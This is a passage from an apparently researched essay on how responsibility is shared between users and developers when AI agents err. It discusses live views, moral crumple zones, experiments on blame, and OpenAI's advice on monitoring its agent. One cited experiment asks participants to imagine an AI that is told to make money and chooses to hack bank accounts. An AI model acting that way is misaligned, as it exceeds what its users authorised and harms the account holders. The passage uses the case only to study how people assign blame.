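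A visible screen can make people trust an agent too little. Chen, Gao and Liang cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A customer who watches an agent choose the wrong pizza might stop using it to compare flights, even if it does that well.

Learning where the agent tends to fail would be more useful. Passi and Singh argue that users can build a more realistic picture of an agent by working out why it completed only part of a task. Two experiments from earlier sections give this some support. In one, some web users stopped an agent before it repeated a mistake they had seen in a previous attempt. In the other, programmers caught more silent defects after researchers showed them their earlier results.

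A live view gives no such feedback. A customer who overlooks the old office address sees an order that seems to go smoothly and may conclude that the agent handles addresses well.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the comparison for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had limited control over the system. In these cases, the operator shields the technology from blame.

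One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash, and media coverage focused on the driver. Two months later, federal investigators wrote in a preliminary report that Uber's software had not recognised the pedestrian as a person, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. The driver had also failed to brake in time.

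At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps. No instrument directly showed the water level they needed to know, and the reading they used instead was misleading. But early headlines blamed human error.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians could not have known, and the manufacturer was blamed. This suggests that a live view might shift blame to the user. A user who never saw the checkout has the same excuse as the technicians, but a live view removes that excuse, even if the wrong address was on the screen for only four seconds.

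Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers.

Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents. They warn that users become "liability sponges" when companies rely on them as the safety mechanism but don't give them the authority or resources to supervise. They want organisations to provide time and training, and to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its credentials. Their argument applies more to an employee who has to supervise several agents on top of a full workload than to someone at home using an agent to order dinner. The home user has full authority over the order, but may not know enough to spot a problem or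 have a stop button that works in time.

### Whom do people blame?

People seem to assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people were asked to imagine a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, where it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. The paper attributes this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions.

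Other studies report mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), blame depended on who had made the decision. When one party ordered the other to hack bank accounts, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. When the order was only to make money and the other party chose to hack, they blamed whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. By that logic, people would blame a customer more for dictating a wrong address than for letting the agent choose one.

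Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, an AI left them one, two, four or six possible actions, and the last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make no difference. A stop button could make users feel responsible for harm that it acts too late to prevent.

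None of these experiments varied whether people could watch the AI at work. A live view could plausibly make others blame the user more, but this is untested.

### What OpenAI asked of users

On its help page for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned that its safeguards did not remove every risk and told users that it "remains important to monitor" the agent. Users could follow most of its advice, but some of it required knowledge or time they might not have.

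| OpenAI's advice | What the user could do | What the user might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the agent | Follow its screen or list of activities | Time to watch, and a view of work in connected apps |
| Stop the task if something seems suspicious | Interrupt the agent or take over the browser | A way to recognise the problem or undo earlier steps |
| Avoid vague requests | Write a narrower request | Knowledge of which details the agent needs |
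| Enable only the necessary apps | Turn the others off | Knowledge of what the agent will read in the rest |

The second piece of advice may be the hardest to follow. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study that included Operator, has a category for cases where something goes wrong and the user doesn't know what. OpenAI was also inconsistent about the first piece of advice, since the phone app's notifications made it easier for users to leave.

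OpenAI did not leave safety entirely to users. Besides its confirmation prompts, the agent refused some tasks and had monitoring for prompt injections. The help page gives advice on using the product and doesn't settle who would be legally liable for a mistake.

*PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for web agents, concluded that awareness without control gave users a worse experience than no awareness at all.

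### What should users answer for?

Users can't hand over all responsibility, because they know things nobody else does. Only the user knows where they want to eat tonight, or whether they would accept a medium pizza if the large one cost too much. Passi and Singh, despite their criticism, call users "necessary to oversight". Many users also want to keep some of the work. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study were happy to delegate routine steps but insisted on making important decisions themselves, such as financial ones that would be hard to reverse.

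It seems fair to hold users responsible for what they request and for what they approve after being clearly shown the relevant facts. A customer who types the wrong address is responsible for the mistake, and one who approves an order that clearly displays the wrong address is at least partly responsible. If the agent accepts an old address and the approval prompt omits it, the developer is mostly responsible, even if the address appeared briefly in a live view.
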